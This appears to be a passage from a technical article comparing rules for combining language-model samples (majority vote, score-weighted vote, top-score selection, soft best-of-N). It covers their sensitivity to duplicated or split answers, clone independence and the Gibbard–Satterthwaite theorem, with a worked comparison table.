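Repeating an answer raises both its vote count and its total score. Two more copies of C, each scored 0.95, would raise its total to 2.85, above A's 2.50 in the score-weighted vote. Similarity-based selection has the same weakness. In the earlier example with four summaries, two more copies of D, the long account of a side issue, would give D the highest average similarity.

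Exact copies with the same score don't affect top-score selection, but a source that submits many different samples gets more chances at a very high score.

Deleting duplicate answers only partly solves the problem, because it also removes the agreement that a vote counts. If the samples come from several sources, a developer can instead limit how many each source may submit.

In voting theory, *clones* are candidates rather than voters. Nicolaus Tideman defined them in 1987 as a group of candidates that every voter ranks with nobody else in between. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone doesn't change whether someone from the group wins or, if nobody from it does, which other candidate wins. Counting first choices fails this test because similar candidates split their supporters.

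An answer written in different forms can split its votes in the same way. If three of the five B samples write "1/2" and two write "0.5", and the program treats these as different answers, A wins the majority vote by four to three. In the weighted vote, if A's samples are split into two pairs with totals of 1.35 and 1.15, B wins with 2.00. Recognising equivalent answers before counting prevents this. Independence of clones covers only this kind of splitting, so a rule can satisfy it and still let someone win by adding copies of a sample.

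### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any voting rule where at least three candidates can win, no single voter always decides, and chance plays no part, some voter can sometimes get a better result by strategically misreporting their preferences. For example, if the one person who voted for C prefers A to B, they could turn B's five-to-four win into a tie by voting for A.

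But samples from a language model have no preferences of their own, so they have no sincere vote to misreport, and their wrong answers are mistakes. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often a vote among samples will be wrong. It becomes relevant when the voters represent people or companies with a stake in the result, for instance if several companies each supply a model and profit from different outcomes. Even then, it shows only that manipulation is sometimes possible, and some rules may be much harder to manipulate than others. It also assumes a fixed set of voters, so it doesn't cover extra copies or padded bills.

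Voters have no reason to misreport their first choice if we draw one voter at random and return that voter's choice. Soft best-of-N with β = 0 likewise returns one sample drawn at random. However, this method is only as accurate as a single sample, and extra copies of an answer still raise its chance of selection.

### How much it takes to change the result

The table compares the four rules on the ten-sample example, with scores limited to between 0 and 1. For soft best-of-N, it shows the most likely answer. Each extra copy of C has the same score as the original, 0.95.

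| Rule | Result now | Smallest rise in one score that changes it | Extra copies of C that make C win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-score selection | C | just over 0.25 | 0 |
| Majority vote | B | no rise is enough | 5 |
| Score-weighted vote | A | just over 0.50 | 2 |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 2 | A (44%) | about 0.36 | 2 |

The majority vote is the hardest to turn toward C because it ignores scores, but it already returns the wrong answer, B. The weighted vote returns the right answer, and overturning it takes a larger score error than overturning top-score selection or soft best-of-N. But the batch is so small and closely divided that changing one sample's answer is enough to change the result under any of the rules.

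The differences between the rules are clearer in larger batches. With 1,000 samples in the same proportions, C would need 164 extra copies to win the weighted vote, 111 to become the most likely result of soft best-of-N, and 401 to win the majority vote. A single sample scoring above 0.95 would still win top-score selection. A large batch does not protect the vote if training has changed the model itself, because a model that has learned to answer 0 fills a batch of any size with zeros.
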